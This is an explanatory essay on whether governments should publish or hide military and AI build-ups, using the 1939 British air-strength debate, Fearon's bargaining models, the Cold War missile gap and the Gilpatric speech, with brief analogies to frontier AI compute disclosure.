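# Publishing or concealing military and AI build-ups: deterrence, alarm and cost

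## What a government can reveal about a build-up, and to whom

A build-up is a sustained increase in arms or another capability that affects the balance of power between states. A government undertaking one must decide how much to reveal. Publishing the figures may discourage a rival from attacking, but it may also frighten the rival into building faster, help it find countermeasures, or show suppliers that they can charge more. The problem is old in military affairs and now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

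In July 1939, the British government held that disclosing its current air strength was contrary to the public interest. On 26 July, about five weeks before the Second World War began, the member of Parliament Vyvyan Adams asked Sir Kingsley Wood, the Secretary of State for Air, whether he would publish the figures three to six months late instead. Wood refused. Adams argued that old figures would do no harm and would help "to foster our national self-confidence". According to Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates, Wood replied that his advisers had told him such figures would give an indication of Britain's rate of expansion.

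Wood's reason is better than it may look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry publishes everything six months late, and that its tables show 1,000 aircraft in January and 1,300 in July. A foreign air staff can't read the July figure until the following January, but the two figures show growth of 50 aircraft a month, and if that rate has continued, the total is now about 1,600. If L₁ and L₂ are the levels at two dates T months apart and the delay is d months, the reader's estimate of the present level is L₂ + d(L₂ − L₁)/T. The delay hides only changes in the rate since the last published date. It therefore hides almost nothing about a steady programme, but it could hide a good deal about one that has just sped up, in which case the rival's estimate would be too low.

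### Existence, level, pace, composition and mechanism

A government can disclose five things about a build-up, including its level, which Adams asked for, and its pace, which Wood was guarding. It can release some of them and withhold the rest.

The most basic thing a government can reveal is whether a capability exists. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for an American defence think tank, gives the example of Tacit Blue, a stealthy surveillance aircraft that flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985. The United States did not acknowledge the programme until 1996. A government can also choose deliberate ambiguity, a policy between admitting and denying that leaves rivals uncertain about a capability's size or existence.

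The level of a build-up is how much of the capability exists at a given date. A government can also publish a planned level. British ministers told Parliament in May 1938 that the home squadrons would reach 2,370 first-line aircraft by March 1940, according to *Air Strength*, a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

Pace is how fast the level is growing, and a government can reveal part of it in several ways. A minister can give the direction and no number. Four weeks before Adams's question, Wood would not state aircraft deliveries but said that production was "showing a continued upward trend" (Hansard, 1939). He can also give a ratio and no base. During the war, Time reported, Wood announced that output of Spitfire and Hurricane fighters had doubled in six months, which could mean a rise from 50 to 100 or from 500 to 1,000. Or he can give the amount spent. In a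 speech reported in Papers Past's *Equal to the World's Best*, less than three weeks before he turned Adams down, Wood said that Britain was spending nearly £2,000,000 a week on aircraft alone, or about £100 million a year. Anyone with a fair guess at the price of an average aircraft could use that figure to estimate the rate that Wood would not publish, though only roughly, since the sum may also have covered engines, spares and prototypes.

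Composition means what the build-up consists of. A fighter force and a bomber force may have the same level and pace but mean very different things to a neighbour. In a statement preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, Wood described Britain's air force as a "balanced force" with aircraft for defence and for the counter-offensive, without giving the proportions of each.

The last is the mechanism, meaning how a capability works and what it depends on. Mechanism matters most for clandestine capabilities, which lose much or all of their military value once the adversary learns how they work. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines them as assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A count of Spitfires is a different sort of secret, because knowing that Britain had 500 of them would not have helped a German pilot shoot one down.

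The same division applies to AI. A disclosure of existence might concern an unannounced model or data centre. Level and pace apply most directly to compute, the hardware and processing that train and run AI models, which analysts measure in chips, electrical power or arithmetic operations. Composition could be the split between training new models and running existing ones, and mechanism could be the training methods. Capability figures, which measure what an AI system can do, complicate the division because they give a level of performance rather than quantity. Examples are a test score or the length of task a system completes. An aircraft count does not measure performance, which is one reason why figures about AI may be harder to interpret than figures about air forces.

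### Disclosure, leaks, demonstrations, bluffs and verification

Disclosure is the deliberate release of information by the party that holds it, to the public or to chosen recipients. A leak happens without the holder's decision, as does what Mahnken calls compromise, the point at which an adversary learns in detail what a system can do. When American commandos lost a secret stealth helicopter in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the wreck revealed the programme, though no one in Washington had chosen to reveal it.

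Outsiders often cannot tell a leak from a deliberate disclosure. In 2015 Russian television broadcast a technical drawing of a nuclear torpedo during coverage of a meeting between President Putin and his generals. In describing the broadcast, Mahnken puts "accidentally" in quotation marks and includes the episode among the ways states reveal new weapons. If the broadcast was staged, the government revealed the weapon but could still deny that it meant to.

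A government can demonstrate a capability through a test, a parade or a flyover. *Signals of strength* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that military strength is hard to gauge from outside, so a government can need to show what it has to deter rivals and assure allies. A demonstration usually leaves the level of capability unclear. According to Mahnken, the Soviet Air Force exploited this at the 1955 Aviation Day parade by flying its small fleet of M-4 Bison bombers in a way calculated to make the fleet look much larger. This was a bluff, a message that its sender knows to be untrue or misleading.

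Verification lets the recipient, or an inspector whom both sides accept, check a government's claims. It is the surest way to detect a bluff, but it involves a transparency–security trade-off, because information that proves a state is complying with an agreement may also help a rival attack it or compete with it. For example, an inspector who counts the bombers at every airfield also learns where the airfields are.

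### Who reads the figure

Adams wanted to encourage the British public, while Wood's worry about the rate of expansion only makes sense if he had foreign governments in mind. The audiences for any figure on a build-up are rivals, voters, allies, legislators, suppliers and lenders.

Allies judge what a government's promises are worth by its strength. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that American nuclear protection of other countries is fading, and that acquiring nuclear weapons has become a legitimate policy option in Japan, Korea and Ukraine. It recommends more signalling, meaning visible and credible communication of capability and resolve. Legislators have to approve the money for weapons programmes, and Mahnken notes that the people who run these programmes gain by revealing what a new system can do, because evidence of performance secures future funding. Suppliers want to know how much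 the government will buy and how urgently, and lenders want to know how much it will need to borrow.

A published figure reaches every audience at once. On 9 March 1939, Sir Kingsley Wood presented the Air Estimates, the Air Ministry's yearly request for money, and told the Commons that they came to over £205 million, against about £18 million in 1934 (Hansard, *Sir Kingsley Wood's Statement*). He needed Parliament to vote the money, so he had to name the sum, and he could not do so without also revealing it to foreign governments. A member of Parliament could see the size of the bill. An aircraft manufacturer could expect years of orders, especially since Wood said that part of the money was for additional manufacturing capacity, and a bank could draw conclusions about the Treasury's needs. A French general might have found the figure reassuring, while a German air attaché could work out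 that the request had grown more than elevenfold in five years.

When its audiences want to hear different things, a government may tell none of them much. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes the position of the German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, in July 1914. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Revealing how firm that support was would have made Germany look like the aggressor, which could have lost Bethmann the support of the Social Democrats at home and of the British public. So he kept quiet and avoided asking the British directly what they would do in a war. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British Foreign Secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had already become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

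### Deterrence, private information and the security dilemma

Most arguments about publication rest on three ideas from the study of international conflict. One is deterrence, which means dissuading a rival from an action by making it expect to lose more than it gains. An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) gives the example of Robert McNamara, then the American Secretary of Defense, who stated publicly that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still strike back. The statement was meant to show Soviet leaders that they would gain little from striking first, because the United States could retaliate. A capability can therefore deter only if the rival knows or suspects that it exists. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said of secret weapons projects that "There's no deterrence in a black program."

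Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other side does not. Fearon uses a small example to show how it can lead to war. Two states dispute $100. Either can fight for the whole sum, and fighting costs each of them $20. If both think their chances are even, each values war at 50 − 20 = $30, and both would accept any division that gives each at least $30. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80 and will not settle for less, so no division of the $100 satisfies both.

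His historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew the quality of his own army and had good intelligence on Russia's, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. In the toy example, with Russia treated as fully certain, these beliefs make war worth $80 to Russia and $30 to Japan. Together that is $110, more than the $100 at stake, so no bargain exists. If Russia had shared the Japanese estimate, a bargain would have had $40 of room. But Japan could not change Russia's estimate by explaining its own. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese forces, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

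Fearon explains war mainly by private information and by the commitment problem, in which states cannot trust each other to keep a bargain even though they agree about who is stronger. Publishing figures does not solve the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligent AI and gives the commitment problem more weight. If that is right, there is a limit to what even complete openness about AI progress could achieve.

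The third idea is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and lead it to respond. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a well-policed country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts and cut off trade. When Germany built up its own fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to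 the Royal Navy. Even an accurate list of warships would not have settled which of the two countries was arming for defence.

### Three meanings of "inflation"

The word "inflation" has three senses in this debate, so a claim such as "secrecy prevents inflation" can be true in one and false in another.

Cost inflation is a rise in what a build-up costs because suppliers, competing buyers or lenders react to news of it. Threat inflation is estimating a rival's strength as greater than the evidence supports. Mahnken warns the United States against it, asking for "healthy skepticism" towards Chinese and Russian weapons that look too good to be true, since money spent on countering them would be wasted. Inflation can also mean exaggerating one's own strength, either as a deliberate bluff, like the Bison flyover, or out of optimism. Mahnken says governments often overestimate their own future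 forces.

A government that exaggerates its build-up can feed threat inflation in a rival country. Early in 1939 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, said that Germany must produce aircraft "in numbers and quality which seem unimaginable". No outsider could check a promise like that. The newspaper article *British Air Strength*, in Papers Past, accepted it and cited it as proof that Britain's programme was necessary.

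Exaggeration and concealment also damage the evidence needed to judge whether to publish. According to a study of crisis bargaining republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, which leaves the historical record uneven and open to sampling bias. The study therefore uses formal models alongside the cases. The models help with the logic but cannot supply missing cases, and cases of successful concealment are presumably missing most often.

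### Four questions to ask of any figure

Whether a government should release a particular figure depends on four things, and Adams's aircraft numbers show how far the answers can diverge.

In Fearon's model of bargaining, an announcement that requires no sacrifice has no effect. Weak and strong states would both say whatever brought them the smallest demand, so the rival learns nothing from it. The rival learns more from actions that a weaker or less determined state might not want to take, such as building weapons or mobilising troops. By this standard, a table of aircraft is only an announcement, although a sceptical reader could compare it with the sums that Parliament had voted.

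Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a trade-off between signalling secret capabilities for political advantage and concealing them to protect their effectiveness in war. Revealing a bare count of aircraft would probably have reduced their effectiveness only slightly, whereas revealing how a new radar worked might have made it almost useless.

A rival may respond to a revealed build-up by holding back, building faster or attacking before the build-up is complete. Most of the criteria that Mahnken proposes for revealing a weapon concern this response: how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it could find a counter and how much effort that would take. In his one-sentence reply, Wood named the rate of expansion as the information to protect but did not say what he feared Germany would do with it.

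Secrecy is expensive because it requires vetting staff, tracking documents and running separate computer networks. But revealing the pace of a programme can also raise costs, because an engine supplier then knows how badly the ministry needs the next delivery and can set its price accordingly.

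## Publishing strength to deter a rival

The simplest argument for publishing the size of a build-up is that a rival who knows how strong a country is will leave it alone. The argument works only if all of these are true:

- The rival would act differently if it knew the real figure.
- The rival will believe the figure.
- The capability will still be useful after the rival has learned of it.
- The rival will respond with restraint, and will not arm faster or look for an advantage somewhere else.

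Most bombers and missiles stay useful after a government reveals them, but clandestine capabilities may not. A government can't easily avoid this problem by claiming to have a secret weapon while hiding how it works. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) expect a rival to disbelieve such a claim.

Deterrence with ordinary weapons also depends on what the rival believes. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the rival's belief in both. Because the three are multiplied, a large force has no deterrent effect if the rival does not believe in it. In Holmes's naval example, Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on the upper deck, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull, so the American ships looked weaker even though they were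 better. A government whose forces are stronger than they look can gain from publishing their strength, provided that people trust what it publishes.

### What the rival has to know

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear deterrence, treated threats as messages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pointed out that a threat cannot influence someone it never reaches, so a person who expects to be threatened may benefit from being unreachable. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he separated brute force from coercion. An army can storm a hill without the defenders knowing it is coming, but deterrence requires the rival to choose to hold back. To make that choice, the rival must know what harm it would suffer by attacking and expect to be better off if it holds back. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes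 that stopping will save him.

A published count of bombers supplies only part of a deterrent message. The rival learns how much damage the owner could do, but not what would provoke an attack or whether the owner would reward restraint.

Fearon's account of war is largely about why messages of this sort fail. His general model extends the $100 dispute described earlier. Set the value of the prize at 1, let p be the challenger's chance of winning a war, and let a and b be the costs of war to the challenger and the defender. War is worth p − a to the challenger and 1 − p − b to the defender. Both do better under any settlement that gives the challenger more than p − a and less than p + b. This range is a + b wide, so a bargain exists whenever war has any cost. If both governments know these quantities and the challenger can make one final demand, it asks for p + b, the most the defender will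 concede, and the defender accepts.

But the defender may know something about its own strength or costs of war that the challenger does not. The challenger must then choose between a modest demand that any defender would accept and a larger one that only a weak defender would accept. Fearon shows that, under very broad conditions, a challenger whose costs of war are not too high will choose a demand that carries some risk of war.

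### A challenger who has to guess

Suppose the prize is worth 100, war would cost each side 10, and the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The defender knows which it is and the challenger does not.

| | Strong defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Value of war to the challenger | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 10 = 60 |
| Value of war to the defender | 70 − 10 = 60 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
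| Most that the defender will concede | 40 | 80 |

If the challenger demands 40, both types accept and it gets 40. If it demands 80, the weak type accepts and the strong type fights a war that is worth 20 to the challenger. The challenger's average payoff is then ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50. It therefore demands 80, and war follows half the time. A demand between 40 and 80 would be worse, because the strong type would still fight and the weak type would concede less than the 80 it was willing to give.

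If the strong defender proves its strength before the challenger decides, the challenger knows that demanding 80 would lead to a war worth only 20 to it, so it demands 40 and gets it. The proof prevents the war and saves the two sides a combined 20.

The challenger will gamble if it believes the chance that the defender is weak, q, is greater than one third. Demanding 80 is worth 80q + 20(1 − q), which exceeds the safe 40 when 60q > 20. A published figure can therefore deter the challenger without fully convincing it that the defender is strong. If the challenger starts from even chances, the figure has to push its estimate of q below one third, which it does if a strong government is more than twice as likely as a weak one to publish such a figure. If the challenger already puts q at a quarter, it will make the safe demand anyway, so publication isn't needed to prevent a war.

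The threshold rises with the cost of war. If war costs each side 30, the safe demand becomes 60, the risky one becomes 100, and war against a strong defender is worth nothing to the challenger. The challenger then makes the risky demand only if q exceeds 0.6. When war would be ruinous, even a modest chance of meeting a strong opponent is a reason for caution, which may help explain why nuclear powers that knew little about each other's forces stayed at peace.

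The strong defender gains nothing by proving its strength. The challenger demands 40, leaving the defender with 60, which is what war was worth to it. The challenger gets the whole saving from avoiding war because only the challenger makes an offer in the example. If the two sides split the saving evenly, the strong defender would concede 30 and keep 70. Even if it captured the entire saving, it would gain only 20, so it should not give up military advantage worth more than that to prove its strength. The example supports publication when the defender has some bargaining power and gives up little military advantage by publishing, but a strong government has much less reason to publish if doing so gives up a lot.

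Whether war breaks out here depends on which type of defender the challenger happens to face. Gartzke (1999) uses this point to criticize Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, a single secretive government that avoided war, or a single open one that ended up at war, is weak evidence about whether publishing strength deters rivals.

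### Bluffs and silence

The weak defender in the example also wants the challenger to think it is strong. If the challenger believes this, the weak defender concedes 40 and keeps 60 instead of 20. Suppose strong defenders always announce their strength and weak ones make the same announcement half the time. A challenger that hears the announcement puts the chance of weakness at one third and has no reason to gamble on demanding 80. The announcement therefore still works when half of weak defenders lie. But every weak defender gains 40 by lying, and if they all lie, the chance of weakness returns to one half and the challenger again demands 80. This is Fearon's result that announcements have no effect when making them requires no sacrifice. Strong defenders are then harmed too, because the challenger no longer believes their truthful announcements.

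A true warning can fail to convince a rival. On 18 July 1914 the German Secretary of State, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was not bluffing, but German leaders knew that he would have said the same if he were, so his statement did little to change their beliefs.

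Costly actions are more convincing. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country and making commitments that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. However, the actions that best distinguish a determined state from a bluffer often create a real risk of war. A published figure avoids that risk but convinces a rival only if the rival can check it.

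If countries could prove their strength at no cost, a rival could work out how strong each one was. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove the quality of his goods at no cost will end up revealing it, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can be applied to missiles. Suppose five countries have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 missiles, and each wants to look as strong as possible. If all are silent, a rival assumes that each has the average, 30. The countries with 40 and 50 therefore prove their numbers. The average among the silent falls to 20, so the country with 30 proves its number too. That leaves an average of 15, so the country with 20 does the same. Only the weakest country is still silent, and the rival can infer that it has 10.

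With arms, this process usually doesn't begin, for three reasons. First, a government can rarely prove its strength without harming its security, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Second, a strong government may prefer to look weak so that it can launch a surprise attack or avoid seeming the aggressor. Japan kept quiet about the quality of its army before 1904, and Russia wrongly took Japan for weak. Third, a rival may not know whether a silent government is hiding anything in particular. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners whatever was there, so rivals could infer little about how many missile sites it had from its refusal to show them.

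### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 the Soviet government greatly exaggerated its missile strength, and many officials in Washington believed it. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. The first Sputnik satellite followed in October. By the end of the year American officials were worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

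On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The CIA took such statements seriously, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (2011). The agency asked the analysts who monitored Soviet broadcasts to study Moscow's rocket claims, and a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

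In the bargaining example, a challenger would have ignored the boast. Khrushchev probably did better because he added his claim about the size of the force to a true claim that it existed. The tests had proved that the missile could fly, and American analysts had no good way to check how many the Soviets had made. Underestimating the Soviet force was also more dangerous for the United States than overestimating it, because an underestimate might lead to its bombers being destroyed on the ground, while an overestimate would waste money.

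Missile test counts available at the time were evidence against a rapid Soviet build-up. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. The intelligence agencies had earlier suspected a crash effort, but the panel concluded that the programme's pace was "deliberate". It still thought that the Soviets might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

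The projections below come from a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, approved in February 1960. Parkinson and Potter compare them with the number of launchers established by later analysis.

| Date | Launchers actually deployed | Agencies' projection | Air Force's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
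| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961 the agencies' projection was between 35 and 50 times the true number.

These numbers mattered because American planners thought that enough missiles would make a surprise attack possible. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960, the largest Soviet programme under consideration would give Soviet planners high assurance of severely damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961. The smallest would threaten the main cities but not the bases.

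Only part of the error was threat inflation. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview for a CIA collection of documents, Bird and Bird call the estimates reasonable but wrong. Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, the analysts inferred that they would deploy it widely. The analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few. The missile was bulky, could not stay fueled for long, and needed an enormous amount of support equipment.

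But the analysts also had evidence against a large force. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a large Soviet programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody had seen signs of activity on that scale. In April 1960, a working group that had reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was failing to find the evidence. That summer its intelligence chief projected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the director of the CIA projected 400 and the Army and Navy 200. Bird and Bird note that each armed service expected the estimates to affect its share of the defence budget, and that the largest exaggerations came from the service likely to gain most from them. The charge of threat inflation fits the Air Force best, though even the Army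 and Navy projected more than twice the eventual total of 91.

The unravelling argument suggests that a government with hundreds of missiles would have found a way to show some of them, so a lack of evidence would point to a small force. American analysts were not confident of this. In June 1961 they wrote that the lack of evidence might mean either that deployment was small or that their intelligence coverage was poor and Soviet security was good.

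Politicians could use the missile gap without committing themselves to a figure, which made their claims harder to refute. John F. Kennedy, who made the gap an issue against the Eisenhower administration, said he wanted to "avoid the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers" (JFK Library, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*).

Americans believed Khrushchev's bluff, but it did not win him the concessions he wanted. In the winter of 1958–59 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on terms that threatened their position in Berlin. NATO held together and he let the deadline pass. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States also started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. A government that exaggerates its strength may therefore prompt its rival to arm against a threat that is smaller than it appears.

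### What the photographs showed, and why Eisenhower did not publish them

The declassified record only partly supports the claim that President Eisenhower had proof against the missile gap and withheld it. The CIA's U-2 aircraft had been photographing Soviet territory from high altitude for several years. They brought back good photographs of the missile test centres but did not cover large areas where the Soviets might have built launch sites. To disprove the gap, the United States had to show that missiles were absent from a vast country, which was not possible with 24 flights.

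Eisenhower also had diplomatic reasons for caution. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and Bird and Bird report that Moscow's complaints, together with hopes for arms control, led him to halt them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. Publishing the photographs would have meant admitting to the flights and probably losing the chance to make more.

His officials instead offered conclusions without the evidence. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. To suspicious senators this looked like a change in the method of measurement. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, testified to them in a secret hearing a week later. When a senator asked whether he didn't know how many Soviet launches had failed or just didn't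 want to say, Dulles answered that the information was sensitive because of its sources. The senators remained sceptical. Their reaction resembled Germany's response to the Russian warning of 1914, except that here a government could not convince its own legislature.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. This exposed the programme and ended its flights over Soviet territory. Corona, a secret American satellite, replaced them. Its first successful photographic mission, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, but these gave no direct evidence about deployed ICBMs. A mission launched on 10 December, six weeks before Eisenhower left office, was the first to photograph an ICBM site. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the missile gap showed every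 sign of being a fiction. He had good grounds for saying so by then, but still no conclusive proof that he could have published.

Better evidence arrived that year. In the spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. The agencies did not accept his claim, and their June estimate still credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 launchers. According to a memorandum of 6 September in the State Department records, opinions ranged from "a few" to 125, and 50 to 100 was probably too high.

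Satellite photographs from June and July showed two ICBM complexes and helped analysts rule out many suspected sites. On 21 September the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, in the estimate printed as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, but the revised estimate was still a great improvement. Its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the eventual total of 91.

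The agencies did confirm part of the Soviet threat, counting 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them able to hit Europe. Khrushchev had exaggerated his ability to strike New York, but he had the missiles to carry out his threats against Paris and London.

### The Gilpatric speech

The Kennedy administration decided to tell the world that the United States was ahead, and did so most fully in *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1961). Gilpatric gave the speech on 21 October to the Business Council, a group of company executives, at Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed long excerpts.

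Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. An enemy move that brought this force into play, he said, would be "an act of self-destruction". His central claim was that the United States could deliver at least as much after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could deliver by striking first.

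In the excerpts he gave no number for Soviet missiles, but he could hardly have made the comparison without a low estimate. He also remarked that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts. Soviet leaders could infer, without learning about the Corona satellite, that Washington knew their boasts were false. The speech therefore did the United States little military harm, since the bombers still worked and the satellite stayed secret.

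Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Robert McNamara had found that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in both missiles and megatons. Yet that June the intelligence agencies were still estimating 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, and the Air Force at least 120. Gilpatric may have remembered an early conviction as more certain than it was.

The dates do not support the common claim that Gilpatric's speech made Khrushchev back down over Berlin. Khrushchev had set a new deadline over the city that summer, but he withdrew it on 17 October, four days before the speech. On 27 October, six days after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in Berlin. Gilpatric did confirm that the speech was related to Berlin and to discussions with NATO allies, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric,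 1986*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting.

An earlier disclosure could have influenced Khrushchev. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had himself promoted the missile gap, leaked the main finding of the new estimate in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200, just enough to consider a surprise attack, to well under 50. Soviet officials could read this three weeks before Khrushchev dropped the deadline. But the column need not have been the reason he dropped it, and Soviet officials already knew how few missiles they had.

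Soviet leaders could learn from the column and the speech that the Americans knew it too. In the terms of the bargaining example, a weak state had been pretending to be strong, and its opponent now announced that it had not been fooled. Such an announcement can prevent a war if the weak state was about to press a demand because it believed its opponent was frightened. A newspaper leak is poor evidence of what a government believes. A speech approved by the president is better evidence, because he would find it awkward to give way to a country his government had just called weaker.

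### Exposure and the missiles in Cuba

Seven months after the speech, in May 1962, Khrushchev proposed to his colleagues that the Soviet Union secretly station nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some participants and historians have linked the two events. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, argued in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that the Soviets already knew of American superiority but must have been alarmed to learn that the Americans knew of it too.

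Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba was plausibly connected to the Americans' discovery that he had been bluffing about the size of the Soviet missile force. The bluff could make up for some of the missing missiles only while Americans believed it, so its exposure gave him a reason to find real ones quickly. The Soviets had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, and they planned to send about 40 launchers for shorter-range missiles to Cuba. That would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers from which they could hit the United States. They already had these types of missiles in quantity or soon would, whereas the September 1961 estimate had expected no substantial growth in the ICBM force until late 1962.

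Khrushchev's memoirs support part of this. He says his main purpose was to defend Cuba, but adds that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. But he could have wanted to correct the balance without Gilpatric's speech, since the Soviet Union would have been just as far behind. He had other reasons to act, too. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles in April 1961 and was placing its own missiles in Turkey. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), give considerable weight to his fear of losing Cuba.

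Exposure was probably a contributing cause, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary. The speech itself mattered even less, since Alsop had already published the main finding and Kennedy's advisers would have known the truth without an announcement.

The bargaining example holds each side's strength fixed, so it doesn't allow for a response like Khrushchev's. In the example, a defender whose weakness is revealed can only concede 80 or fight a war it will probably lose. A real government can also try to become strong before its rival can take advantage, and it may accept great risks to do so.

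## Capabilities that lose value once revealed

In the 1960s the United States Navy was very successful at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried ballistic missiles. Revealing this would have strengthened Gilpatric's message by showing that part of the Soviet nuclear force might not survive the first days of a war. But American leaders kept it secret because they feared that the Soviets would build quieter submarines. Green and Long report that a spy ring eventually gave the secret away, that the Soviets did respond, and that the Americans needed years to recover some of their lost tracking ability.

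### When to reveal and when to conceal

In 2016 Robert Work, then the American Deputy Secretary of Defense, described his department's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That statement doesn't specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal. Green and Long theorize that a state is more likely to signal a clandestine capability if it has another way to do the same job and if the adversary might not be able to counter it. For example, a navy that can find submarines by three methods still has two others after it reveals one. In their theory, a state should conceal a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

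Earlier scholars mostly held that states have little reason to reveal capabilities that lose value once known. Holmes attributes this view to their focus on crises and wars, when a government may need its secret advantage within days. In a long peacetime competition, a government may never need that advantage, and an impressive display can help it keep its allies and win new ones.

The alleged American programme CANOPY WING meets both conditions for concealment. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed it in the early 1980s to interfere electronically with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. It could have been very valuable in a war, and the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States did not reveal it to them. But the case also shows how concealment can fail. The public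 knows of the programme through the other side's spies, and Green and Long think the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. If they did, the United States lost the military advantage without getting any deterrence from the programme.

In the opposite case, from September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and Soviet officials lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing American intercepts of Soviet air defence communications, which also revealed to Moscow that the Americans had been listening. Intercepting these low-level voice messages was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their Air Defence Forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. Green and Long suggest that this may be why Washington felt able to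 release the intercepts. The release embarrassed the Soviet Union politically rather than deterring it.

Submarine tracking lies between these cases. The Americans had trouble replacing it, which favoured concealment, but building quieter submarines can't have been cheap or quick for the Soviets, which favoured disclosure. The balance could change over time. Holmes writes that early Soviet missiles had such a short range that the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast. Longer-range missiles later let the submarines stay near home, in "bastions" that Soviet ships and aircraft could protect. Such changes led both governments to reconsider what to reveal.

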